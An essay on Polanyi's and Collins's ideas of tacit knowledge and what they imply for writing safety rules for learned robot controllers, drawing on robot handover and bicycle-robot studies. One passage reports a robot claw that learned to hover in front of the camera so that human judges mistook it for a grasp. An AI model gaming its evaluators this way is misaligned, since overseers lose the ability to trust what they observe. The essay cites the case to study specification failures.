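# Tacit bodily knowledge and written safety rules for learned robot controllers

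## Tacit skill, written rules and robots that learn

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully describe. A nurse uses it to steady a patient just before the patient stumbles, and a furniture mover uses it to feel that the far end of a wardrobe is about to slip. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, numbers or formulas so that others can use it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the mid-twentieth century that much human skill stays tacit however hard people try to describe it. For decades this was rarely a problem for robot engineers, because industrial robots stood behind fences and repeated programmed movements. Robots now work within arm's reach of people, and many learn their movements through training, but someone still has to write down what they must not do.

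### A robot hands over a heavy tool

A robot arm passes a three-kilogram wrench to a worker on an assembly line. As the worker reaches for it, they may tighten their grip, look away, lose their balance or wince. A human colleague handing over the wrench would adjust to any of these cues, usually without thinking. Which of them could an engineer put into a written rule?

When people hand objects to each other, their grip follows a regular pattern. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review for roboticists, describes a straight-line relation between how hard the giver grips and how much of the load the giver still carries, except when either person carries very little of it. The exchange takes half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), and *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) found that most people let go of a heavy object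 more slowly than a light one. People do this every day, but researchers needed force sensors to establish these patterns. A robot giver is worse placed than a person because it can measure the forces that pass through the object but not how tightly the receiver is holding it. A rule about grip therefore has to rely on something else that usually goes with grip. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* proposes that once the load starts to shift to the receiver, the robot may assume that the receiver's grip is sufficient.

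A camera can estimate where a worker is looking, and *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023) cites evidence that gaze gives information about the timing of a handover. But when a worker looks away, the robot may need to wait because the worker is distracted, or let go because the worker has such a sure hold on the wrench that they are already looking at the bolt.

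Loss of balance and wincing are even harder to handle with written rules. "Stop if the worker winces" is easy to write, but the engineer must then decide what pattern of pixels or forces counts as a wince. The right response is also unclear. If the worker stumbles, perhaps the robot should hold on to keep the wrench from landing on a foot, or perhaps it should let go to avoid pulling on the worker's arm.

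### Collaborative robots and learned controllers

A collaborative robot is a robot used in an application where it shares space or contact with people. Manufacturers shipped nearly 150,000 of them in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported by Manufacturing Dive. The introduction to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the international standard for industrial robot installations, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. It gives the example of a robot that handles a hot metal bolt and one that handles a box of paper tissues, which can pose different risks even when the kind of task is the same. The international standard, published by ISO (2025), does not cover healthcare, consumer products or any place open to the public.

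A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. In a programmed controller, an engineer writes explicit rules, such as opening the gripper when the force reading at the wrist crosses a threshold. A colleague can find that rule in the code, object to it and change it. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. When it lets go of a wrench depends on a great many numerical weights adjusted in training, rather than on a line of code, and nobody can read those weights as a rule.

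Many current learned controllers, including Google DeepMind's, are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said that a version of its model small enough to run on the robot itself could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Some of these models are already in commercial use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* that, according to the robotics company Nomagic, one runs in live warehouses and has halved the number of times a person must step in because of the robot.

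*Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026) shows how a robot can learn to let go of an object. A humanoid robot held a box in both hands while an operator with a virtual-reality headset steered it. Eight people each took the box from it 50 times. Sometimes they pulled right away. At other times they hovered their hands near the box, tapped it or tugged it the wrong way before pulling to take it. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model on recordings of the camera images and the robot's posture. The full version was also trained on the forces at the robot's fingertips. The model's only written instruction was "Get the box and pass it to human".

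That sentence contains nothing about when to release, but the recording procedure still relied on explicit knowledge. Each participant said aloud when the real pull began, and the operator let go about one second later, a convention the researchers chose and could state. Training supplied the link between the feel of a pull and the moment when a person would announce it.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

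The specification problem is the difficulty of writing instructions for a system such that following them achieves their purpose. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) gives an example. A robot arm had to open its gripper when the force between the person and the object exceeded one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. The rule was meant to detect that the person had taken hold. The robot followed it exactly, but it opened its gripper at chance touches and dropped things. Across 12 participants and 30 kinds of object, the person had a firm hold at release in only 67.5% of trials.

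A more carefully designed rule did no better, succeeding in 65% of trials. Under this rule, the robot released an object once the person had taken up 80% of its weight, with a minimum of half a newton for very light objects. The robot dropped light objects, and it held on to heavy ones when the receiver had gripped them but was not lifting.

These percentages probably exaggerate the danger to a worker who can see, because Li and colleagues blindfolded their participants so that nobody could make up for a bad release by reacting quickly. The written rules failed in the judgement of three experts, who watched the videos without knowing which method was in use and agreed substantially on whether each grip was firm. The participants' own ratings would not have shown the problem. They gave the one-newton rule the best average scores for both usability and low workload, by small margins, ahead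 of a method that almost never dropped anything.

### Four ways to put a cue into a safety system

In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements come in several forms, each of which limits what an engineer can guarantee. For bodily cues, it is useful to distinguish numeric limits, formal constraints, learned constraints and plain-language rules. The handover can be expressed in all four forms, with different results.

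A numeric limit is a maximum or minimum on a measurable quantity. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) gives two typical examples. The gripper in that study opened when the person pulled with at least three newtons in the direction of the handover, or after ten seconds if no sufficient pull followed the robot's request. Anyone can read such limits, test them and argue about them. Anyone can also see that, after ten seconds, the gripper would release a wrench weighing about 30 newtons even if the worker had turned to talk to somebody.

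A formal constraint is a condition in mathematics or logic that the robot's estimated state must always satisfy. Li and colleagues built their successful method around one. After contact, the robot moves the object slightly up and down and records how the hand resists. Call the commanded vertical velocity *u* and the vertical force from the hand *f*. The robot fits two slopes to its recent readings:

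- *f* = *a* · *u* when the gripper moves up
- *f* = *b* · *u* when the gripper moves down

A hand that only touches the object from below resists downward motion but not upward motion, so *a* stays close to zero, whereas a hand closed around the object resists both. If *L* is the object's weight, the gripper may open only when the fitted model predicts that the hand can produce three forces at permitted speeds: *L*/2 upward, half a newton upward and half a newton downward. The prediction must hold for every pair of slopes inside the 99% confidence region of the estimate, so that the robot does not release the object when the estimate is too uncertain. With this condition, the success rate rose to 97.5%.

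"Firm grip" can therefore be defined in writing, though few people would have found this definition by introspection, and it works only because the robot may probe instead of waiting passively. Li and colleagues concede that a strong sideways push can cause the model to err, and they tested only rigid objects.

Formal constraints more often concern collisions. Engineers enforce them with a safety filter, which checks each proposed movement and alters any that would break a constraint. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several recent attempts to attach such filters to vision-language-action models. *VLSA* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the models work from raw images while the formulas need precise geometry. A constraint on balance would need a variable for balance and a reliable estimate of it. Gao and colleagues similarly note that software can verify a logical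 formula exactly and still be wrong about whether its terms apply. A proof that the gripper never opens unless the worker is steady gives little protection if the perception software classifies a stumble as a step.

A learned constraint is a boundary between safe and unsafe that a system infers from examples, corrections or labels. In the box experiment, this boundary was part of the controller. During one trial, a participant gave two pulls that peaked at 3.8 newtons and lasted about a fifth of a second each, and the robot held on. When the participant kept up the same force for about a second and a half, the robot let go. Across 100 trials with ten new participants, Marra and colleagues' full system released or held correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for a version without touch sensing.

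No threshold on force alone could separate those pulls, but a written rule that combined force, direction and duration might. Marra and colleagues did not test such a rule; they compared versions of their own system. Their full system did worst on short, sharp pulls that should not have triggered a release, getting only 60% of those trials right. This is where a safety engineer would most want it to be reliable, because a stumbling worker would pull on the wrench in much the same way.

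Learned constraints also reflect the blind spots of the people who supply the labels. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp. The researchers had to add visual depth cues before the judges could tell the difference.

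A plain-language rule is a safety instruction in ordinary words that a model has to interpret. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) studies collections of these rules, called constitutions, which developers place at the start of a model's prompt. For the wrench, one might write, "Keep hold of the tool until the worker has it securely, and stop if the worker seems distracted, unsteady or hurt." This rule covers every cue in the case, but it leaves the hard part, what "unsteady" looks like, to the model's training. The model must also recognise the cue in time. Marra and colleagues' controller carried out 0.8 seconds of movement before it took new readings, which is longer than an average handover between two people.

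Simpler instructions need no interpretation but can make the task impossible. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a Google DeepMind reasoning model that halts the robot when a person comes close and lets it resume only when the space is empty. That rule is sensible for a robot tidying a room, but it would prevent a robot from handing someone a wrench.

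Whether a bodily cue can be specified therefore depends on the form of specification, and anyone who claims that one cannot be specified needs to state which form they mean. A single force threshold cannot specify a firm grip, but a three-force condition can for rigid objects, and plain language can in two words. A wince takes one word in plain language but has no obvious number, and collecting training examples of it would be unpleasant.

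### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what Polanyi's account implies, in particular whether a skill that its owner cannot describe must also be impossible for an outside observer with instruments to describe. Finding out whether a particular cue is measurable requires experiments on people. These experiments can isolate the cues that observers use and compare what those observers perceive with what they can report, though usually under more controlled conditions than those in a factory. The measurements behind safety standards instead concern how much force and pressure a body can take, and they apply whatever the person is thinking or intending.

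Robot experiments test rules directly, but with few trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot with no failures in 50 trials could still, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, a robot making 200 handovers a shift would drop eleven or twelve wrenches. Accident records and reports on robots in use can reveal failures that researchers did not think to test, but investigators can record only the cues that somebody noticed. Surveys of experts are weaker evidence because they show what practitioners believe, but they may be the only evidence available for hazards too rare or too new to count.

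## What Polanyi said, and what follows for written safety rules

Polanyi's interest in tacit knowledge began with how scientists work. According to Smith (2003), in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he was born in Budapest in 1891, worked as a physical chemist in Berlin, emigrated to Britain when Hitler came to power, and in 1948 moved from a chair of physical chemistry at Manchester to one in social sciences. As he recalled in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he could find no rules that explain how a researcher hits on a good idea, and no firm ones for confirming or refuting a proposed solution. He turned to everyday perception and bodily skill to find the ability that rules didn't explain, and described what he found at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) grew out of lectures at Yale, and Smith quotes its starting point: "we can know more than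 we can tell".

Polanyi thought that a furniture mover who feels a wardrobe slipping cannot describe the cue because of the way he uses it, not because nobody has asked him carefully enough. If Polanyi was right, an engineer who has to write a safety rule needs more than a better interviewer.

### Relying on one thing to attend to another

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguished focal awareness, which is attention to a thing itself, from subsidiary awareness, which is reliance on a thing in order to attend to something else. Someone using a blind man's stick for the first time feels it jerking against the palm and fingers. With practice the jerks seem to disappear, and the person feels the far end of the stick knocking against a kerb or a table leg. The hand still receives every jerk, and the person needs them to find the kerb, but now knows them only as a kerb at the end of the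 stick. Polanyi called the kerb the *meaning* of the jerks.

People likewise recognise a friend's face, or see that the friend is annoyed, with only a vague idea of which features they are using. Polanyi mentioned that the British police kept a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that the result still served as only one clue among others. To show how delicate recognition is, he also told a story about Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. A robot engineer might also take the story as a hint that people rely on kinematics, the measurable course of a movement, which a still picture does not contain. It is only an anecdote, though, and the film would also have shown the man from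 more angles.

In medical percussion, a doctor taps the patient's body and judges from the sound and feel what lies underneath. Polanyi chose this example because it combines manual skill with skill in interpretation. A clumsy tap gives the doctor a poor cue to interpret. The robot that Li and colleagues built also had to act to get its evidence, by moving an object slightly up and down before letting go.

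Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. Polanyi wrote that a skier racing downhill is intensely aware of every part of his body but still could not give the principle that keeps him upright. He also cited a 1959 experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they could not feel it. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. In the 1966 article, Polanyi separated *marginal* clues, which a person could notice by looking at them directly, from *subliminal* ones, which nobody can experience in themselves. A good interviewer may get an expert to notice a marginal clue. No interview will bring out a subliminal one, though Hefferline's amplifier did detect the twitch that his subjects could not feel.

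A person cannot rely on a cue and examine it at the same moment. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can lose the ability to continue. Polanyi thought this explains why experts describe their own skill so badly. They know each cue by what it contributes, and it seems different when they stop using it and examine it on its own.

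### The bicycle rule

Polanyi's best-known example is a formula. To correct a lean, a cyclist has to steer towards the side on which the bicycle is falling and follow a curve. If *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance, then

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

The faster the bicycle, the wider the curve that will save it; the greater the lean, the tighter the curve has to be. Polanyi gave only this proportion. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, derives the full equation by setting the torque that topples the bicycle equal to the torque that the turn produces:

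*R* = *v*² / (*g* sin *A*)

Here *A* is the angle of lean and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles the sine is almost exactly proportional to the angle, so the two versions agree. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour) with a lean of 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed and the same lean, the radius is a quarter of that, about 7 metres. At the original speed with a lean of 10 degrees, it is about 15 metres.

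Cyclists constantly make such corrections without calculating them. In a lecture at Duke University, *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (1964), Polanyi said that the formula would not help him if he could not already ride. He called such knowledge true but ineffective unless the rider possesses it tacitly. The formula fails to help a rider for several different reasons, not all of which apply to a machine.

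One problem with explicit rules is the time it takes to apply them. In the same lecture, Polanyi described people wearing spectacles that swap left and right. They know that whatever they see on the right is really on the left, but they still cannot walk about the room because applying this rule takes too long. The psychologist George Stratton, who did the first experiments with inverting spectacles in 1896, could find his way about after eight days of practice wearing them.

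The formula is also hard to use while riding because it starts from quantities the rider does not know, such as an angle of lean of 5 degrees. Even a rider who knew that the turn should have a radius of 29 metres would have to convert that into a movement of the handlebars.

Tsoukas (2002) points out in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that the formula also leaves out many other factors that affect cycling. *The stability of the bicycle*, in Physics Today, describes the odd bicycles that the chemist David Jones built to find out what some of these factors might be. One had an extra front wheel spinning backwards, to test whether gyroscopic forces keep a bicycle up. Another had its front forks reversed and was very stable when someone pushed it off without a rider, which suggests that a bicycle's balance does not depend only on the rider's steering.

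A computer with sensors for speed and lean can calculate the radius before the bicycle falls any further, so a machine can overcome the first two obstacles with the right equipment. The sociologist Harry Collins later built on this difference between rider and machine. The third obstacle remains, because anything the engineer leaves out of the formula will also be missing from the machine's behaviour unless another part of the system supplies it.

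### What taking a skill apart can recover

Motion studies break a skilled movement into its elementary acts. Polanyi accepted that they identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, that this can help in training, and that somebody might well find out how people balance on bicycles. But he pointed out that people could ride before anyone had found out. He added that motion studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each fragment still has to discover the knack of coordinating them.

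Polanyi therefore treats making tacit knowledge explicit as a matter of degree, though not everyone reads him that way. Tsoukas criticises management writers who treat tacit knowledge as raw material awaiting "conversion" into explicit knowledge, and holds that people can only display it in what they do. In the 1962 paper, Polanyi did deny that the process could ever be complete, which partly supports Tsoukas. But he also wrote that switching attention to the particulars *reduces* the tacit character of knowing, and that explicit inference replaces it to this extent. Gulick takes a middle position in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, holding that people can sometimes work out afterwards what they were relying on, but that some deeply embodied skills may never be describable. A partial conversion may be enough for a safety engineer, because a rule for letting go of a wrench does not have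 to contain everything a good colleague knows about handing one over.

Polanyi also said that a complete rule would have to specify the particulars on which a skilled person relies and the relations by which they combine. These two requirements are a useful test for any proposed safety rule. "Release at one newton" specifies one particular and no relation. Li and colleagues' three-force condition includes several forces and specifies how they must occur together, which may be why it did so much better. Polanyi argued that complete rules, if they were possible, would turn every art into a set of mathematical operations and so destroy it as art. That might matter to a violinist, but it is no reason to object to a complete rule for a gripper.

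Polanyi had a better argument about conflicting cues. In a demonstration by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, the viewer looks into a room with a boy in one corner and a grown man in another, and sees the boy as taller. The room is skewed but looks normal. Someone trying to reconstruct this perception as reasoning could assume that all rooms are rectangular and conclude that the boy is taller, or assume that boys are smaller than men and conclude that the room is crooked. Both premises are sensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions, and neither settles which one to use. An engineer faces the same difficulty with the worker who looks away while reaching for the wrench, because the averted gaze fits both a rule for waiting and a rule for letting go. Polanyi noted that tapping the walls of the Ames room with a stick will eventually break the illusion. The robot may similarly be able to resolve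 the conflict by gathering more evidence before choosing.

Polanyi also thought that analysis could be useful. He used the word *physiognomy* for any characteristic appearance, whether of a face, a disease or a species. He conceded that although taking a physiognomy apart tends to make us lose sight of it, we understand it more deeply if we then put the parts back together. In the 1966 article he added that alternating between the two steps can develop meaning. Unfortunately, he did not take the idea further, though it describes fairly well what researchers do when they measure human handovers and then build what they have learned into a robot.

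### Pointing, maxims and apprenticeship

Polanyi argued that teaching succeeds because the pupil makes up for what the teacher cannot say. This was his reply to the objection that teachers must be able to tell what they know, since they do teach people to swim, to diagnose and to drive. Even defining an ordinary word comes down to pointing at things and naming them. Philosophers call this an ostensive definition, and Polanyi thought the term conceals a gap, because the pupil still has to work out what the examples have in common. A supervisor who points to a stumbling worker and says "unsteady" might mean the feet, the flung-out arms or the speed of the fall. Labelled training data leave the same gap. The robot claw learned to hover between the camera and the object because its judges' choices had something other than grasping in common.

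Defining a word by listing features leaves the features themselves to be defined. Polanyi observed that every man differs from every other in all particulars, and that if we try to define "man" by listing characteristic features, each feature is again a name for things that differ from case to case. An engineer who defines "unsteady" as "swaying and taking quick steps" now has to define "swaying". A numeric limit stops the regress, since a sensor either reads more than one newton or it does not, but the reading may not be what the engineer cared about.

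Polanyi used the word "maxims" for rules that leave this work to the user. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces his definition from *Personal Knowledge*, which says that maxims can guide an art only when a person integrates them into a practical knowledge of it, and that they cannot replace that knowledge. "Keep hold of the tool until the worker has it securely" is a maxim. It is almost too obvious to mention to an experienced colleague, but a person who had never handed anything to anyone would hardly know how to start following it.

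Polanyi imagined someone who has never seen a car but has learned a driving manual by heart. This person must first match the parts of a real car to the illustrations, then sit at the wheel and try to do what the text prescribes. As the skill grows, the text moves to the back of the driver's mind, until the driver hardly refers to it. Polanyi concluded that all explicit knowledge depends on somebody's tacit understanding of how to apply it, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Tsoukas makes the same point about maps. To use one, a traveller has to find their position on it, trace a route, and match that route to the actual station and street corners.

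Polanyi thought that skills, which rules alone can't fully convey, survive from one generation to the next through apprenticeship. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that Gulick quotes, he wrote that an apprentice who watches and copies a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including some that the master does not know. *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* quotes a stronger statement from Polanyi, that an art which nobody can define precisely is passed on *only* through examples. That "only" seems too strong, since he also believed that motion studies and maxims can help.

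Apprenticeship also has a drawback that matters more for safety than for Polanyi's purposes. In the longer version of the passage, which Front Porch Republic prints, Polanyi says the apprentice must trust the master and imitate uncritically. An apprentice who does so cannot tell the master's skill from the master's bad habits. A learner who saw only the recordings that Marra and colleagues used to train their robot could easily mistake the operator's one-second delay for part of the skill.

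### What Polanyi denied of machines

This account is compatible with a machine following a formula. In the Duke lecture, Polanyi granted that a machine could calculate the position of every object in a pair of stereoscopic photographs, and that a computer could work out a route from a list of the positions of towns. But he could "hardly think of any purpose" for such a mass of object coordinates, and said that it could never replace what a person sees in one glance with both eyes. Such coordinates now have a clear purpose, because a safety filter needs them to keep a robot arm away from a person. Polanyi also argued that tacit perception is superior in principle as well as in practice, because no explicit operation can produce the sensory quality of depth, the way solid objects look to someone who sees them. Whether or not he was right about that, it does not affect whether the arm stops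 in time.

Two years later, in the 1966 article, Polanyi again distinguished a mind from its outward actions, and a safety rule is about outward actions. In his view, people would be right to deny that a machine thinks or feels, even if it behaved exactly as something with a mind would.

One passage in that article does look like an obstacle. Polanyi wrote that no mathematical expression covers the shape of a lion or the way it pounces on an antelope, and that the same is true of the shapes and coordinated movements of countless other living things. If he was right, a worker's stumble is probably no easier to express. But a safety rule only has to distinguish stumbles from the other things workers do, such as reaching and bending, and the boundary between two kinds of movement can be much simpler than either of them. Whether that boundary is simple enough to write down has to be checked for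 each cue.

Polanyi made a further argument that this reply does not refute. In the 1962 paper, he argued against the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to study behaviour without reference to minds. He objected that an observer can pick out the outward signs of a mental state only after recognising the state. For example, a researcher who wants to measure flinching first needs somebody who can tell a flinch from a shrug. Finding a rule for detecting flinches therefore takes human judgement, even if the rule can then be applied without it.

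### Five predictions

Polanyi wrote nothing about robots that learn their movements, so the five predictions below are inferences from his account. Most are about people: the experts engineers interview, the workers who label examples, and the operators who demonstrate a task.

1. *Rules gathered by asking experts omit cues that the experts use.* This follows from subsidiary awareness, and Polanyi believed that psychologists had already shown it on a small scale. In an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, people saw a series of nonsense syllables and received an electric shock after some of them. Before long they showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet when questioned they could not identify them. (The psychologist Charles Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 but, on Polanyi's telling, accepted it in 1960.) To test the prediction on nurses or furniture movers,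 a researcher would ask them for their cues, then hide or alter one cue at a time and see which changes affect their judgement. The prediction fails if the experts' own list already contains every cue that turns out to matter. Success would not show that the missing cues are beyond anybody's reach. Polanyi himself remarked that once someone had identified the particulars in such experiments, people could readily observe them.

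2. *A list of separate cues does worse than the whole pattern.* Polanyi held that a cue looks different in isolation from the way it looks when it is doing its work, and that the relations between cues carry part of the meaning. A fair test gives both sides the same information. One group, or one version of a controller, scores grip, gaze and posture separately and adds up the scores, while the other judges the complete movement. If the checklist does as well, the prediction is wrong. Even if it does worse, an engineer need not give up on writing, because a formula can state relations as well as items.

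3. *A written rule works only for a user who can already recognise the cases it names.* The result that would count against this is a novice who cannot tell steady workers from unsteady ones, receives the rule "stop if the worker is unsteady", and then applies it as well as an experienced colleague. The researcher must measure the novice's ability to recognise the cases *before* handing over the rule. Otherwise anyone who succeeded could be credited afterwards with some hidden ability to recognise them, and the prediction could never fail. It looks weakest for numeric limits, since a force sensor needs no feel for human intentions in order to register three newtons. Polanyi could answer that somebody must still judge that three newtons at the gripper means a person taking the wrench. The engineer makes that judgement once, at the design stage, and the robot goes on applying it in situations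 where the engineer would have judged differently.

4. *Examples pass on more than instructions do.* Here the comparison is between learners who spend an hour watching and copying handovers and learners who spend the same hour on written guidance. Both groups then face objects and partners they have not met before, since otherwise the first group might simply remember what it saw. Equal or better performance from the readers would count against Polanyi. Psychologists have run experiments on verbal instruction in perceptual skills that bear on this. His view of maxims suggests adding a third group that receives both, because a rule ought to help most once the learner has some skill for it to guide.

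5. *Imposing explicit control on the parts of a skilled movement damages the whole.* This is the batsman looking at his bat. It fails if skilled people can direct their attention to their own fingers or feet and perform as well as before. Polanyi did not expect the damage to be total or permanent. He wrote in 1966 that meaning is tenacious, and that its destruction is hardly ever complete.

The fifth prediction concerns human attention and applies to robots only by analogy. On Polanyi's account, a pianist falters because his attention has shifted from the music to his fingers. A safety filter that alters the movement of a robot's wrist does not distract the robot from anything. If the handover then goes badly, this may be because the filter moved the arm into a position that never occurred in training, and the controller has not learned how to continue from there. An engineer could look for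 this failure by running the same controller with the filter on and off, but the result would not be evidence about what happens to pianists.

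## Whether a skill people cannot describe can be specified for a machine

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins, who took up Polanyi's bicycle formula, sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from putting it into words. He thought only one of the three was hard to give to a machine.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins wrote that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) retells an example from Collins, who in the 1970s visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Nobody succeeded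 using written sources without also talking to somebody with experience. The electrical properties of one lead mattered, and early builders who copied a working laser correctly made this lead short without knowing why.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but Collins attributed this to human limits ("that's just us"), since a machine could scan a page and type it out as fast as any person. He also gave the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. A bicycle would therefore topple about two and a half times more slowly there, giving its rider more time to apply a rule. He suggested that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might be able to ride on Earth by following Polanyi's formula.

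*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains it by comparing a salute with a greeting. Anyone who repeats the movements of a salute has saluted, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion. The same movement in the wrong setting may come across as a joke, as hostile or as mad. Collins's book also analyses a master baker's work. A machine can take over much of it, but cannot judge how much variation in a loaf is acceptable.

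The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. A worker handing over a wrench may know that one end is heavier but not think to mention it (relational), feel when the other person has hold of it (somatic), and know how long one can keep a colleague waiting before it becomes rude (collective).

Collins's argument about machines can be set out in five steps:

1. If someone can explain a task scientifically, or build a machine that does it, then people can make the knowledge behind it explicit.
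2. Balancing, typing and similar skills are physical processes, and only the limits of human bodies keep people from doing them by rule.
3. People can therefore make somatic knowledge explicit, at least in principle.
4. Collective knowledge comes from taking part in social life, which nobody can yet explain or build into a machine.
5. Collective knowledge therefore resists machines, "as far as we can foresee".

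Collins added the qualification himself, and allowed that some genius might explain the social tomorrow.

### The expert's knowledge and the hazard

Thornton rejects the idea that building a machine can make a person's knowledge explicit. A skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, a beginner has to look for each one, and a typing robot, Thornton assumes, knows nothing, yet all three carry out the same task. On Collins's account, the typist's knowledge becomes less tacit as soon as somebody builds the robot, even if the typist never hears of it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins has described the task and not anybody's knowledge of it. Collins had already admitted a related difficulty. He wanted to treat knowledge as "stuff" that people pass around while also holding that only humans know anything, but he had not found the right way to put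 this.

Thornton seems to be right about knowledge, but his objection makes the rule-writer's job easier. An engineer who wants a robot to steady a patient has to describe the hazard, perhaps as the patient's weight moving beyond the feet faster than the patient can step, rather than what an experienced nurse feels. The case of the laser builders shows that such a description can include things no expert knows, since someone could have found the short lead by measuring several working lasers, without interviewing anyone.

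Even a perfect record of a nurse's knowledge might leave out some hazards. Nurses do not have grippers that can trap a finger, so they have had no reason to learn how to avoid trapping one.

Separating the hazard from the expert's knowledge works best when the hazard can be defined physically, as a fall can. "Rough handling" is harder to define this way, because whether a patient finds a firm grip reassuring or humiliating depends partly on custom. To describe it, an engineer would need some of the collective knowledge that Collins thought machines could not have.

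### Robots that ride bicycles

Engineers have tested Collins's suggestion about cycling. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes how early work on the equations of bicycle motion led to machines that balance by steering. One of them, Ghostrider, drove itself outdoors at high speed. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) lists programmed controllers that could balance a bicycle and steer it to a target. Somatic knowledge of this sort therefore does not prevent engineers from programming a machine to perform the skill.

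Polanyi's formula would not have been enough for these machines, however. At zero speed it gives a curve of zero radius for every angle of lean, which is no use for balancing a stationary bicycle. Steering alone works poorly at low speed, so engineers used to add spinning wheels, gyroscopes or pendulums. The formula also describes a curve the bicycle is already following, and leaves out the brief steer to the left that a bicycle needs to enter a fast right-hand turn.

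Bokser and colleagues built their Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a 23.5-kilogram robot that reaches 8 metres per second, around a child's bicycle frame. Most of its mass is in a jointed upper body that it can throw about. Its controllers learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The robot can stand still, ride backwards and jump onto a table one metre high. It also turns on the spot by repeatedly lifting its front wheel and setting it down to one side, a movement the engineers call a "shimmy-turn" but did not design.

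Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) report in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* that the same robot completed 94% of its jumps onto single tables, 67% of runs over two tables and 50% of runs over three. It completed 97% of its attempts at a longer routine, in which it gets up from an upside-down crouch, jumps on and off a table, does a front flip and lies down again. Nobody could have worked out these limits by inspecting the controller, so the engineers had to find them by running the robot.

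Fahmi and colleagues write that defining a flip directly through the score is "often impractical", so they gave the controller an example movement to imitate. But six months earlier, Bokser and colleagues at the same institute had reported a front flip learned without demonstrations. Learning by imitation resembles apprenticeship as Polanyi describes it, except that there were no recordings of expert bicycle robots to copy. The imitation method can start from a physically impossible example and improve on it, so a robot that learns from such an example gains a skill that the example did not contain.

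The engineers still wrote the scores and the simulation, which contains the laws of mechanics. For hopping, they also scheduled when the wheel should touch the ground. They did not write the rule that links a particular lean to a particular movement of the handlebars. The robot therefore supports Collins's view that machines can have bodily skills, but casts doubt on his view that building the machine makes the skill explicit.

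### A skill in a machine is not yet a description

Collins counted a machine as a form of explanation because he thought no one would build one unless they could use and interpret it. That was reasonable in 2010 and still holds for a programmed bicycle, but engineers can use a learned controller without being able to interpret it.

Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, argues that neural networks reproduce the gap Polanyi saw between clues and the whole they indicate. A network receives many small inputs, combines them in intermediate layers, and produces an output with a meaning that no single input has. The intermediate layers do not divide the world as human concepts do, so any rule people write to summarise them is approximate and has more exceptions as new cases appear. Lowney concludes that a machine which bakes bread or rides a bicycle has not made the skill explicit.

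Collins answers that neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, so each one is ultimately a chain of definite steps. Lowney replies that a complete physical description of a steam engine would not reveal whether the engine was working or broken, because those words describe the engine in relation to its purpose. Collins and Lowney are using "explicit" in different senses. An engineer could print every calculation that a controller makes while handing over a wrench, and the printout would be fully explicit in Collins's sense. But the engineer could not find in it the condition under which the robot lets go, which a safety rule needs to include.

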